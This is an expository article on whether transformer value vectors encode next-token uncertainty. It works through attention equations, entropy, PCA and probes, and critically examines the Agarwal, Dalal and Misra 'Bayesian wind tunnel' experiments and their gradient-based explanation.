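# Value vectors and model uncertainty in transformers: what the geometry shows about internal confidence

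## What does it mean for value vectors to encode uncertainty?

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Inside the network, each token in the text has a vector, a list of numbers, that is revised layer by layer. Part of that revision is attention, which moves information from one position in the text to another. The vectors that attention moves are called value vectors. If their arrangement reflected how uncertain a model is about the next token, researchers might be able to measure its confidence from these vectors, without relying on what it writes about itself.

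The claim that value vectors encode uncertainty comes from three papers by Naman Agarwal, Siddhartha Dalal and Vishal Misra, who call the series the Bayesian Attention Trilogy. They use the term "value manifold" for a low-dimensional curve or surface along which a vector's position varies with uncertainty. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) trains small networks on artificial tasks where probability theory gives the correct degree of uncertainty at every step. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives how ordinary training changes value vectors, and *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) looks for the same geometry in published language models such as Pythia, Llama and Qwen.

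### One attention head

A transformer keeps a vector $x_i$, called the residual stream, at every position $i$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it.

An attention layer contains several heads that work side by side. Each head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value vector for every position:

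$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. For each $i$ the weights are positive and add up to 1, and in a language model they cover only position $i$ itself and the positions before it. The head adds up the value vectors in these proportions. The result is the attention output $g_i$, which a further matrix $W_O$ converts into an addition to the residual stream:

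$$g_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_O\, g_i$$

Every head in the layer makes its own addition. (Models also rescale $x_i$ before the multiplications, which these formulas leave out.)

Value vectors are easily confused with attention outputs, which are weighted averages of value vectors. Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose value vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the output (0.9, 0.1), and equal weights produce (0.5, 0.5), but the value vectors are the same in both cases. The trilogy uses "value" for both. The plot of the value manifold in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* shows attention outputs. In the work on published language models, Agarwal and colleagues use actual value vectors. For each prompt, they concatenate the final token's value vectors from all the heads in the last layer.

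Since $v_j$ is computed from $x_j$, it can carry context that earlier layers have brought to position $j$, but it doesn't have to. In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models whose value vectors in the last third of the layers depend only on the token at each vector's position. In a 12-layer model with 135 million parameters, this slightly improved the loss on held-out text, from 0.854 to 0.845 bits per byte. Such value vectors can reflect uncertainty only to the extent that the token's identity predicts it. So if ordinary models do order their value vectors by uncertainty, they learned the ordering in training, and attention could work without it.

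### Predictive entropy

The usual measure of a model's uncertainty about its next token is the Shannon entropy of its output probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, or predictive entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of options, when all are equally likely (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026, *Kernel Token Contradiction*). If the logarithm is base 2, entropy is measured in bits.

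If a model gives four candidate tokens probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. The likely token contributes 0.97 × 0.044 ≈ 0.04 bits, and each of the others contributes 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.07. If each token gets 0.25, the entropy is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is 15.6 bits. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so the first distribution has the same entropy whether the model puts 0.97 on "Paris" or "Rome" as the capital of France.

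For a task with known probabilities, Bayes' rule gives the correct distribution. The entropy of that distribution, called the posterior entropy, is a standard for judging the model's own entropy.

### Points along a curve

The joined value vectors of one prompt can contain a thousand or more numbers, too many to inspect directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, called the first principal component (PC1). It then finds the direction at right angles to PC1 with the most remaining variation, and so on. The share of variance explained by a component is the fraction of the total spread that lies along it.

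For example, five prompts might be plotted at (−2, 1), (−1, −0.5), (0, −1), (1, −0.5) and (2, 1), forming a shallow bowl. The points spread most from left to right, so PC1 is the horizontal axis. It explains 74% of the variance, and the bend of the bowl accounts for the other 26%. If the entropies of the model's predictions for these prompts are 0.2, 0.9, 1.5, 2.8 and 4.0 bits from left to right, the bowl is a simple entropy manifold, because a prompt's position along the curve indicates how uncertain the prediction is relative to the others. The curve is one-dimensional, but PCA needs two components to cover it, so PC1's share of the variance can be well below 100% even when the points lie on a curve.

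Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two orderings agree. It replaces each value with its rank and runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. In the bowl, horizontal position and entropy have a ρ of 1. Swapping the entropies of two neighbouring dots lowers ρ to 0.9. Agarwal and colleagues use PC1 of the value vectors as the entropy axis in their experiments. PCA doesn't determine the sign of a component, so they choose the sign that makes larger values go with higher entropy.

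PCA picks its directions without using entropy, whereas a probe is fitted to predict it. The probe is a simple model, often a linear one of the form $\hat{H} = w \cdot v + b$, that researchers fit on the vectors of some prompts and test on others. They commonly report its success as $R^2$, the share of the variation in entropy that its predictions explain. If entropy in the bowl varied with a dot's height instead of its horizontal position, PC1 would not correlate with entropy, but a linear probe would still recover it perfectly.

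A probe can also succeed by using something that is only correlated with what it is meant to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that may rely mainly on the word's identity, which correlates with its category. Similarly, few words are likely after "United" and many are likely after "the", so a probe can predict some of the entropy just by identifying the last token.

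### Few dimensions, correlation and use

The claim that value vectors encode uncertainty can mean three things. The weakest is that the vectors occupy few dimensions. A stronger version is that their position in those dimensions correlates with entropy. The strongest is that the model uses this position to produce its output.

Vectors can occupy few dimensions without their positions correlating with entropy. Shuffling the entropies among the points on the bowl, for example, would remove the correlation but leave the shape unchanged. This can also happen in trained networks. Agarwal and colleagues compared two architectures without attention on a task that requires tracking a hidden state. In an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, PC1 explained 92.3% of the variance in the final layer's activations, yet a linear prediction of entropy from those activations reached an $R^2$ of only 0.004.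 In Mamba, a newer design, PC1 explained 21.9% and the $R^2$ was 0.40. A dominant direction shows that something varies a lot across the vectors, but identifying it takes a separate measurement.

Correlation without use is harder to spot, because some correlation with entropy is expected near the end of a network even if the model doesn't use it. Entropy is a function of the output probabilities, the model computes those probabilities from the final residual stream, and a last-layer value vector is a partial copy of what that stream held shortly before. In the last layer, the final token's value vector can affect the next-token prediction only through the weight $\alpha_{TT}$ that this token, at position $T$, gives to itself. If that weight is close to zero in a head, the head's value vectors for final tokens could line up perfectly by entropy, yet removing them would change almost nothing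 because the residual stream would still carry the information forward.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found such a gap in an image model trained to count objects. In its final layers, linear probes recovered the total count with more than 90% accuracy from patches that contained an object. Yet when Huang and Chang copied the activations of such a patch from a run on a two-object image into a run on a one-object image, the model's answer did not change. In the middle layers, where the probes were much less accurate, the same copying changed the answer from one to two. The output therefore need not depend on the activations where a probe works best. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features used by a single probe, and found that removing those the model also used flipped the model's output substantially more than removing the same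 number that only the probe used.

A model causally uses the uncertainty encoded in its value vectors if moving those vectors towards the high-entropy end makes its predictions less certain. Researchers can establish this only by intervening in a running model.

### Uncertainty about what?

Even a perfect encoding of predictive entropy would capture uncertainty about the next token. This uncertainty, ignorance of a fact, and the probability of being wrong are three different things.

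Consider the prompt "I toss a fair coin and it lands on". An ideal predictor gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, so its entropy over the two is 1 bit, the maximum for two options, even though it is missing no knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses the same case to explain aleatoric uncertainty, which no further context or training data can reduce. Uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge is called epistemic. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), however, every model tested was biased towards heads, and models without instruction tuning generally gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. At 70%, the entropy is 0.88 bits, which describes the model's distribution rather than the coin's.

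*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) compares two observers of a coin of unknown bias. One has seen one head in two tosses, and the other has seen twenty in forty. If every bias was equally plausible at the start, the probability that the next toss is heads after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. This is 0.5 for both observers, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. One more head moves the first observer's probability to 0.6 but the second's only to 0.51. Predictive entropy does not capture this difference in how much evidence supports a prediction.

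Language models do not track the evidence consistently either. Li and colleagues gave nine of them the results of 64 tosses and measured how many new tosses the resulting belief was worth. An ideal observer's belief would be worth 64. The models' beliefs were worth 20 to 53 when the prompt listed the tosses one by one, and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals.

Entropy can also be high because many continuations are right. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) contrasts "Vänern is", which has several natural continuations, with "Vänern is the largest lake in", where the next word is largely fixed. High entropy suggests a gap in the model's knowledge of geography after the longer prompt, but not necessarily after the shorter one. Dentan and colleagues make a similar distinction within a single generated sentence about a product, where a split between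 "699" and "499" in the middle of the price is doubt about a fact, but a split between "an" and "the" just after it is a choice of wording. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) points out that probability may be spread over different spellings, such as "Paris" and "paris", so a model with no doubt about the city could still show a full bit of entropy.

A model can have low entropy and still be wrong. For example, a model that has picked up the popular myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains might, when asked if it is true, give "yes" a probability of 0.97 and "no" 0.03. Its answer would be false, but its entropy would be only 0.19 bits, about a fifth of that of a fair coin. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes this failure in a system that consults outside sources when a model's entropy is high. The method can work because wrong answers generally had higher entropy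 than correct ones. But common misconceptions, such as a well-known but incorrect quotation, had low entropy, so the system did not look them up.

Models make confident errors not only when they hold misconceptions but also on questions they can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then put them in a different setting, such as a child's request for help with a school project. The model then answered some of them incorrectly. Between 10% and 40% of these errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones.

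A model trained to decline questions it cannot answer produces "I don't know" with low entropy. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that entropy alone cannot distinguish such a refusal from a confident correct answer.

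## Do value vectors track uncertainty in small models where the correct uncertainty is known?

On ordinary text, researchers can compare the arrangement of a model's value vectors with the entropy of its predictions, but they can't tell whether that entropy is right because nobody knows how uncertain the model should be. The first paper by Agarwal and colleagues avoids this problem by using artificial tasks, called "Bayesian wind tunnels", where the correct uncertainty is known. In one of the two main tasks, the model works out a random one-to-one mapping from examples, and in the other it tracks a hidden state that changes over time.

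### A random mapping

The mapping assigns each of 20 input symbols a different one of 20 output symbols. The model sees the pairs one at a time and has to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs. Suppose it has seen 7 → 12, 3 → 5 and 18 → 1, and the next input is 9. The output cannot be 12, 5 or 1, because other inputs already have them. Every mapping was equally likely at the start, so each of the 17 remaining outputs has a posterior probability of 1/17.

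At step $k$ the model has seen $k-1$ pairs, which leaves $20-k+1$ possible outputs. The posterior entropy is therefore

$$H_{\text{Bayes}}(k) = \log_2(20-k+1)$$

| Step | Outputs left | Entropy (bits) | Drop from the step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.32 | – |
| 2 | 19 | 4.25 | 0.07 |
| 11 | 10 | 3.32 | 0.14 |
| 17 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.32 |
| 18 | 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |
| 19 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

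Only the last step removes one bit of uncertainty, though Agarwal and colleagues say that every step does. The average drop is 0.23 bits, and most of the early drops are below 0.1 bits.

Uncertainty about the whole mapping, by contrast, falls most with the first pair. It starts at 61.1 bits, since there are 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) possible mappings, and the first pair removes 4.32 bits. Early pairs therefore give a lot of information about the mapping but barely narrow the next prediction.

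The number of mappings is also the argument against memorisation, since no training run could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. The January 2026 version of the paper calls memorisation "provably impossible", and a later version calls it "computationally infeasible". The weaker wording is more accurate because short contexts recur. There are only 400 possible one-pair contexts and 144,400 two-pair contexts, so a network could store the right answers for the first few steps. After five pairs there are about 3.5 trillion contexts, too many for a lookup table to be realistic.

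### A changing hidden state

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a process that moves between states an observer cannot see and emits a visible symbol at each step. The HMMs in this task have five states and five symbols. Table $T$ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and table $E$ gives the probabilities that each state emits each symbol. Every sequence has its own random tables, which the transformer receives along with the symbols. After each symbol, the transformer must give the probability of each hidden state.

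The correct answer follows from a standard recursion. If $b_t(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ after $t$ symbols, and $o_t$ is the latest symbol, then

$$b_t(s) \propto E(o_t \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s \mid s')\, b_{t-1}(s')$$

The sum updates the old belief for one state transition, and the factor $E(o_t \mid s)$ gives more weight to states that often emit the new symbol.

A simpler process has two states, A and B, and stays in its current state with probability 0.9. State A emits x with probability 0.8 and y otherwise, while state B emits x with probability 0.3 and y otherwise. An observer who starts with equal probabilities and sees x should give A a probability of 0.73, which leaves an entropy of 0.85 bits. If the next symbol is y, the possible change of state first lowers the probability of A to 0.68, and seeing y then lowers it to 0.38. The entropy rises to 0.96 bits because x is evidence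 for A and y is evidence for B.

In the mapping task, entropy can only fall as new pairs appear, but in the HMM task it can rise or fall, and two sequences of the same length can have very different entropies. Memorisation is also impractical in the HMM task because the tables contain continuous probabilities, so almost no two sequences share them.

### How closely the outputs match Bayes' rule

The transformers are tiny by current standards, with between two and three million parameters. Agarwal and colleagues trained the mapping model for 150,000 steps. Their main measure is the average gap between the entropy of the model's prediction and the posterior entropy:

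$$\text{MAE} = \text{average of } |H_{\text{model}} - H_{\text{Bayes}}|$$

On the mapping task, the error is 0.007 bits in the latest version of the paper and 0.003 bits in an earlier one. Both are small even compared with the first drop of 0.07 bits, so the model's output reflects the loss of a single option out of 20.

The HMM results vary much more between versions. In the January 2026 version, a transformer with 2.68 million parameters had an error of 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training. On sequences of 50 symbols, the error was almost 400 times as large, at 0.029 bits. A feed-forward network of the same size, without attention, had an error of about 0.4 bits at both lengths. Later versions, which add other architectures, give the transformer's error as 0.049 bits, about 650 times the January figure for 20 symbols. The match is no longer near-exact, though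 the error is still only 2% of 2.32 bits, the maximum entropy for five states.

Two further checks support the HMM result. Results varied much less across training runs from five random starting points than between the transformer and the feed-forward network. Permuting the labels of the hidden states left the error almost unchanged, so the model had not learned patterns tied to particular labels.

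Since entropy ignores which options are likely, a matching entropy does not guarantee a matching distribution. If only outputs 4 and 9 remain in the mapping task, a model that splits its probability equally between 12 and 5 still has the correct entropy of 1 bit. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the correct distribution $p$ to the model's distribution $q$ catches such errors:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

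The KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the third paper, Agarwal and colleagues report a divergence below 0.05 bits for the HMM task. For comparison, a model that gives a fair coin a 63% chance of heads has a divergence of about 0.05 bits. The KL check therefore rules out gross errors like the one in the example, but it does not show that the model is as precise as the smallest entropy errors suggest.

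Agarwal and colleagues also removed parts of the trained networks. Removing any one layer increased the error more than tenfold on both tasks. In the mapping model, one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than any other, and removing it alone severely disrupted the predictions. In the HMM model, switching off attention in the top two layers multiplied the error by about 21 on sequences of 20 symbols and by more than 60 on sequences of 50. The networks clearly depend on these parts, but removing a whole layer or head removes everything it computes, so these ablations cannot show whether the models use an ordering by entropy.

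### A curve that appears late in training

The evidence about geometry comes mainly from the mapping model. Agarwal and colleagues applied PCA to its attention outputs at two stages of training and coloured each output by posterior entropy. After 100,000 steps, the low-entropy outputs sat in a tight cluster. After 150,000 steps, they had spread out along a smooth curve ordered by entropy.

Over the same period, the first layer's attention pattern hardly changed, while predictions improved, mostly at late positions, where the entropies are furthest apart. If the states with one, two and three remaining outputs are almost in the same place, later computations have little to distinguish entropies of 0, 1 and 1.58 bits. Once the states spread out, a small network can easily give each its own level of confidence. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that training first settles where attention goes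 and then refines what it carries, and they offer an explanation based on the gradients of the training loss. The timing fits this account, but two snapshots cannot establish that the spreading caused the improvement, since both could result from changes elsewhere in the network.

It is also unclear which output the plot shows. Its caption describes each point as a "head output or block attention output" and then adds "whichever you used", apparently a leftover drafting note. A head output comes from a single head, whereas a block output combines all the heads in a layer. Neither is a value vector, so changes in attention weights alone could produce the curve.

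The usual figures for the curve come from the companion papers, not the paper that describes the experiments. In the second paper, Agarwal and colleagues state that PC1 explains 84–90% of the variance and that its correlation with posterior entropy exceeds 0.9 in absolute value. The third paper gives the same 84–90% range for "last-layer value vectors" on both tasks. It also describes a mapping task with 10 symbols and an error below 0.1 bits, whereas the first paper has 20 symbols and a much smaller error. Ten symbols allow only 3.6 million mappings, which is fewer than the number of sequences there would be in a training run of 150,000 steps with 25 sequences per step. These differences make it hard to tell which model, task or even kind of vector the 84–90% range describes.

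Agarwal and colleagues also tested where information about entropy enters the network in the first paper's models. For each block, they fitted a linear probe for posterior entropy to the residual stream before the attention or feed-forward step, then applied the same probe after it. They report that the feed-forward steps reduced the probe's error most, and conclude that these steps do most of the numerical updating while attention moves information to where it is needed. However, the caption first treats negative changes as improvements and then positive ones. A probe fitted before a step can also do worse after it because the step shifts the activations, even if they contain just as much information. If the conclusion is right, value vectors in later layers may be ordered by entropy because feed-forward steps have already written entropy into the residual stream.

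### Entropy or position?

If no input appears twice, every state at step $k$ of the mapping task has the same posterior entropy, $\log_2(21-k)$. Colouring the points by entropy therefore groups them the same way as colouring them by position, and a curve ordered by entropy is also ordered by position, and vice versa.

The reported correlation does not help show whether PC1 tracks posterior entropy or just the step number. If PC1 encoded only the step number, in equal increments, its correlation with posterior entropy over the 20 steps would still be 0.93 in absolute value, or 0.96 without the last step, where the answer is certain. Both values exceed the reported threshold of 0.9, and a rank correlation would be perfect.

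Attention can easily produce such a signal. If a head attends equally to all $k$ tokens so far, the first token has a weight of $1/k$. If that token has a distinctive value vector $v_1$ and all the others share a value vector $\bar{v}$, the head's output is

$$g_k = \frac{1}{k}\, v_1 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right) \bar{v}$$

The outputs then lie on a straight line in order of position, even though the head computes nothing about probabilities. Late positions bunch together on this line because 1/19 and 1/20 differ by less than 0.003. This bunching would look much like the low-entropy cluster at 100,000 steps.

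Trained networks contain signals of this kind. *Contextual Counting* (2024) studied a small transformer that had to count the ones in a marked region of a sequence. The first principal component of the ones' value vectors encoded their position relative to the markers, although the model had no built-in signal for position. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), linear probes on a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, recovered the running count of a repeated token with an $R^2$ above 0.99 from the first layer onward, even though the model answered with the wrong count. A clean ordering by count therefore does not show that a network represents uncertainty or that its output depends on the count.

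However, the mapping model may be able to use position to set its confidence, because the number of outputs left is 21 minus the step number. It could then use the earlier pairs to decide which outputs to exclude. The late states spread out where small differences in position change entropy the most, which is some evidence that the spreading is linked to the prediction. But a signal for the number of outputs left would only work as a signal for uncertainty as long as the two change together.

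Repeated inputs would help show whether the curve encodes entropy or position. After the model has seen ten different pairs, the posterior entropy at step 11 is 3.32 bits for a new input but zero for a repeated one, because the answer is already known. The repeated input should therefore lie at the same end of the curve as the states from step 20 if the curve encodes entropy, or next to the new input if it encodes position. The plot of the mapping model colours points only by entropy, so this comparison can't be made from it.

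The HMM task, as designed, separates entropy from position. Agarwal and colleagues plotted the entropy of the model's predictions for eight test sequences, and it followed the rises and falls specific to each one, which a model relying on position alone could not do. This removes the position confound for the outputs, but it does not show how the HMM model's value vectors are arranged, and the plotted curve comes from the mapping model.

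A more direct test would compare states at the same position. Let $z$ be a state's coordinate on PC1, $H$ its posterior entropy, and $\bar{z}_t$ and $\bar{H}_t$ their averages at position $t$. The correlation within positions is

$$r_{\text{within}} = \text{corr}\left(z - \bar{z}_t,\; H - \bar{H}_t\right)$$

In the mapping task without repeats, $H - \bar{H}_t$ is always zero, so the correlation is undefined however much data is collected. It is well defined in the HMM task, but the sequences there come with different tables, and some tables make the hidden state easier to infer. A direction that encoded only how informative the tables are would correlate with entropy at every position without tracking the evidence in the sequence. Comparing different symbol sequences from the same HMM would rule out this explanation too.

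### Low dimension without uncertainty

Later versions of the first paper add a comparison with an LSTM and Mamba on the HMM task. A single direction accounts for over 90% of the variance in the LSTM's final layer, but a linear readout recovers almost none of the posterior entropy. In Mamba, no direction dominates, yet a linear readout recovers part of the posterior entropy.

The networks' errors agree with the readouts. The LSTM misses the correct entropy by 0.416 bits on average, about as much as the feed-forward network without attention. Mamba's error is 0.027 bits in the latest version (0.024 in an earlier one and 0.031 in the second paper), which is lower than the transformer's 0.049. The LSTM therefore fails at the task despite having by far the more dominant direction, and Mamba does best with activations that spread over many directions. Judged by variance alone, the LSTM's final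 layer would have looked like an even better example of an entropy manifold than the transformer's. The LSTM does learn the mapping task, which only requires tracking which outputs have appeared, so its failure is specific to beliefs that have to change with the hidden state.

Mamba's readout improves gradually, from an $R^2$ of 0.025 in its first layer to 0.40 in its ninth. Its final activations form five clusters, one for each hidden state, and entropy varies within each cluster. This arrangement is natural for the task because a belief over five states consists of five probabilities that add up to 1, which leaves four free dimensions. Entropy is zero at the five corners of this space, where one state is certain, and 2.32 bits at the centre, where all five are equally likely. It therefore depends on the distance from the corners, not on the position along any one line.

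This geometry also determines what PCA should find. With random tables, no state is special on average. If a network stored only the five probabilities, on equal scales and in linear form, the variance would be equal in all four dimensions and PC1 would explain 25% of it. In Mamba, PC1 explains a similar share, 21.9%. Entropy would have no linear correlation with any of the probabilities. Its covariance with each is the same by symmetry, and the five covariances must sum to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so each covariance is zero. A linear probe for entropy would therefore have an $R^2$ of zero, even though the network would contain everything needed to compute it. Mamba's $R^2$ of 0.40 means that its activations also contain something more directly related to entropy. The LSTM's near-zero $R^2$ does not by itself prove that the information is missing, and its large output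 error is stronger evidence for that.

An earlier paper, *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), also found the full belief in a transformer. It trained the model on an HMM with three states. The possible beliefs about the current state form a fractal inside a two-dimensional triangle, and a linear projection of the final residual stream closely reproduced that fractal. The network therefore represented which states were likely, not just how uncertain it should be.

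Agarwal and colleagues write that transformers learn the same corner geometry as Mamba on their HMM task. That is hard to reconcile with the third paper's claim that PC1 explains 84–90% of the variance in last-layer value vectors on both tasks. Five evenly placed corners cannot produce such a dominant direction, so the value vectors would have to contain another signal with much more variance than the belief. That signal could be entropy, but it could also be position or how informative the tables are. The published layer-by-layer comparison covers only Mamba and the LSTM, so it gives no $R^2$ for the transformer's value vectors.

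## Why might training arrange value vectors by entropy?

In their second paper, Agarwal and colleagues derive how training changes attention weights and value vectors, and argue that these changes produce the entropy curve. The derivation covers a single attention head without a residual stream. It explains why value vectors specialise, but showing that they become ordered by entropy requires further assumptions. Two rival explanations predict some correlation with entropy even if the model has no separate signal for it.

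### The two gradients

The head computes its attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ and attention output $g_i$ in the usual way. In this simplified model, $W_O$ converts $g_i$ directly into a score for each token, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p_i$. The loss is $L = -\sum_i \ln p_{i,y_i}$, where $y_i$ is the correct next token. Its derivative with respect to the attention output is

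$$u_i = W_O^\top (p_i - e_{y_i})$$

where $e_{y_i}$ has a 1 for the correct token and a 0 for every other. This is the error signal at position $i$. Moving $g_i$ a little way along $u_i$ raises the loss, and moving it the opposite way lowers it.

A change in $v_j$ reaches $g_i$ scaled by $\alpha_{ij}$. Adding up the effects on all the positions that attend to $j$ gives the update for the value vector, with learning rate $\eta$:

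$$\Delta v_j = -\eta \sum_i \alpha_{ij} u_i$$

For the attention scores, let $b_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$, the rate at which the loss rises as $\alpha_{ij}$ grows. The weights must add up to 1, so raising one score lowers all the other weights. The derivative of the softmax is $\partial \alpha_{ik} / \partial s_{ij} = \alpha_{ik}(\delta_{jk} - \alpha_{ij})$, where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. Therefore

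$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = \sum_k b_{ik}\,\alpha_{ik}(\delta_{jk} - \alpha_{ij}) = \alpha_{ij}\left(b_{ij} - \mathbb{E}_i[b]\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}_i[b] = \sum_k \alpha_{ik} b_{ik}$$

Training subtracts this gradient, so attention moves towards positions where $b$ is below average, because their value vectors do more to reduce the loss. (The paper sometimes describes attention as moving towards above-average values of $b$, which contradicts its own equation.)

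### One update

Suppose a head attends equally to two positions, with value vectors $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$. There are two possible next tokens, A and B, and $W_O$ leaves the output unchanged, so the logits are (0.5, 0.5) and each token has a probability of 0.5. If the correct token is A, then

- the error signal is $u = (0.5, 0.5) - (1, 0) = (-0.5, 0.5)$;
- $b_1 = -0.5$ and $b_2 = 0.5$, with an average of 0;
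- the score gradients are $0.5 \times (-0.5) = -0.25$ and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

With a learning rate of 1, the first score rises by 0.25 and the second falls by 0.25, which moves the attention weights to 0.62 and 0.38. The update adds $-0.5u = (0.25, -0.25)$ to both value vectors, which become (1.25, −0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). The new output is about (0.87, 0.13). The probability of A rises to 0.68, and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.91 bits.

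In this first step the two value vectors moved by the same amount because they had equal attention. In the next step the first receives 62% of the error signal and moves further than the second. Agarwal and colleagues describe this feedback. A useful value vector receives more attention, so it gets a larger share of later updates and becomes more useful still. When several positions attend to the same value vector, it moves in a direction that reduces their error on average, and opposite errors cancel. Value vectors therefore come to serve particular groups of positions.

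The equations also suggest why attention might settle before the value vectors do. With two positions, the gradient for the first score equals $\alpha_1 \alpha_2 (b_1 - b_2)$. The factor $\alpha_1 \alpha_2$ falls from 0.25 when attention is equal to about 0.01 when the weights are 0.99 and 0.01. At those weights, the first value vector still receives 99% of the remaining error. This fits the mapping model, whose curve spread out after its first-layer attention had stabilised.

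### The analogy to expectation-maximisation

Agarwal and colleagues compare this process to expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for sorting unlabelled data points into clusters. The E-step calculates how likely each point is to belong to each cluster. The M-step then moves each cluster's centre to the average of the points, weighted by those probabilities. In the analogy, attention weights are the membership probabilities and value vectors are the centres.

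Agarwal and colleagues present the comparison with EM as an aid to intuition. EM updates its centres using observed data, while value vectors respond to errors passed back from the loss. EM never lowers the likelihood it is maximising, but they derive no such guarantee for attention. EM alternates between its two steps, but their counterparts in ordinary training happen simultaneously. The E-step's assignments also depend on how well each cluster explains a point, whereas a head must set its attention weights before the correct token is known.

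A test of this idea used a single head trained on sequences of 2,000 symbols from a "sticky" Markov chain. The chain has eight symbols arranged in a ring. At each step, it repeats the current symbol with probability 0.3 and otherwise usually moves to a nearby one. The head receives a noisy vector for the previous symbol and predicts the next one. One version of the training alternated updates to the value vectors with small updates to the other parameters, as in EM, and the other used ordinary gradient descent.

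After 1,000 steps, the EM-like schedule had a loss of 1.896 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), an accuracy of 26.9% and a predictive entropy of 1.908 nats. Gradient descent had a loss of 1.918 nats, an accuracy of 26.75% and an entropy of 1.928 nats. The theoretical minimum is 1.883 nats, and a uniform guess would have an entropy of 2.079 nats. Another version of the paper gives an entropy of 2.077 nats for gradient descent, almost the same as a uniform guess, so it is unclear how much the EM-like schedule helps.

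In a PCA plot, the value vectors moved further and more consistently under the EM-like schedule, which is evidence of specialisation. But the task can't show an ordering by entropy, because its symbols form a ring and the next symbol is equally uncertain whichever symbol came before. Apart from the effects of noise, every position has the same correct entropy.

### From specialised values to an entropy curve

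The error signal depends on $p_i - e_{y_i}$, which has one entry for each token. Averaged over the possible next tokens, this difference is $p_i - p_i^*$, where $p_i^*$ is the correct distribution. Training therefore pushes the model towards the correct probability for each token. Neither gradient contains an entropy term, but if the probabilities are correct, the entropy is too.

If the correct token in the worked example had been B, the update would have moved the output to (0.13, 0.87) instead of (0.87, 0.13). Both outputs have an entropy of 0.91 bits, but they lie on opposite sides of the starting point, where the entropy is 1 bit. The line through these three points orders them by which token is more likely, and entropy is lowest at both ends.

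An entropy curve therefore needs further assumptions, including that the head's input already reflects entropy. Training changes the matrix $W_V$ rather than each value vector separately. Since $v_j = W_V x_j$, the matrix can stretch or discard directions in $x_j$ but can't compute a nonlinear quantity such as entropy. Earlier layers would have to do that, and the single-head derivation doesn't include them. In the first layer, $x_j$ contains only the token and its position.

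Entropy, or something that changes with it, must also account for more of the variation than the identity of the likely tokens does. This may be more likely in the mapping task because the correct entropy depends only on the number of remaining outputs. But after ten pairs there are 184,756 possible sets of remaining outputs, all with the same entropy, and their points would need to be in almost the same place on the plot to form a clean curve. The gradients do not guarantee this, though training could still produce it.

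### Entropy is decodable by default

A simpler explanation is that late activations determine the next-token distribution and therefore its entropy. For logits $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ and entropy $H$ in nats,

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial \ell_i} = -p_i(\ln p_i + H)$$

Raising a token's logit lowers the entropy $H$ if the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$ and raises it if the probability is below that. So unless the distribution is uniform over its options, a small change in some direction will usually alter entropy, even if no part of the network represents entropy. Final-layer value vectors should keep some of this relationship unless $W_V$ removes it.

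The strength of the resulting correlation depends on the prompts. With two possible answers, "yes" and "no", entropy depends only on the size of the difference between their logits. If "yes" leads by 0, 2 and 4 on three prompts, the entropies are 1, 0.53 and 0.13 bits, so the logit difference ("yes" minus "no") ranks the prompts perfectly by entropy. Adding two prompts on which "no" leads by 2 and 4 reduces the correlation to zero. A dataset in which the model usually favours one answer could therefore seem to show an entropy axis that would not appear in a balanced dataset.

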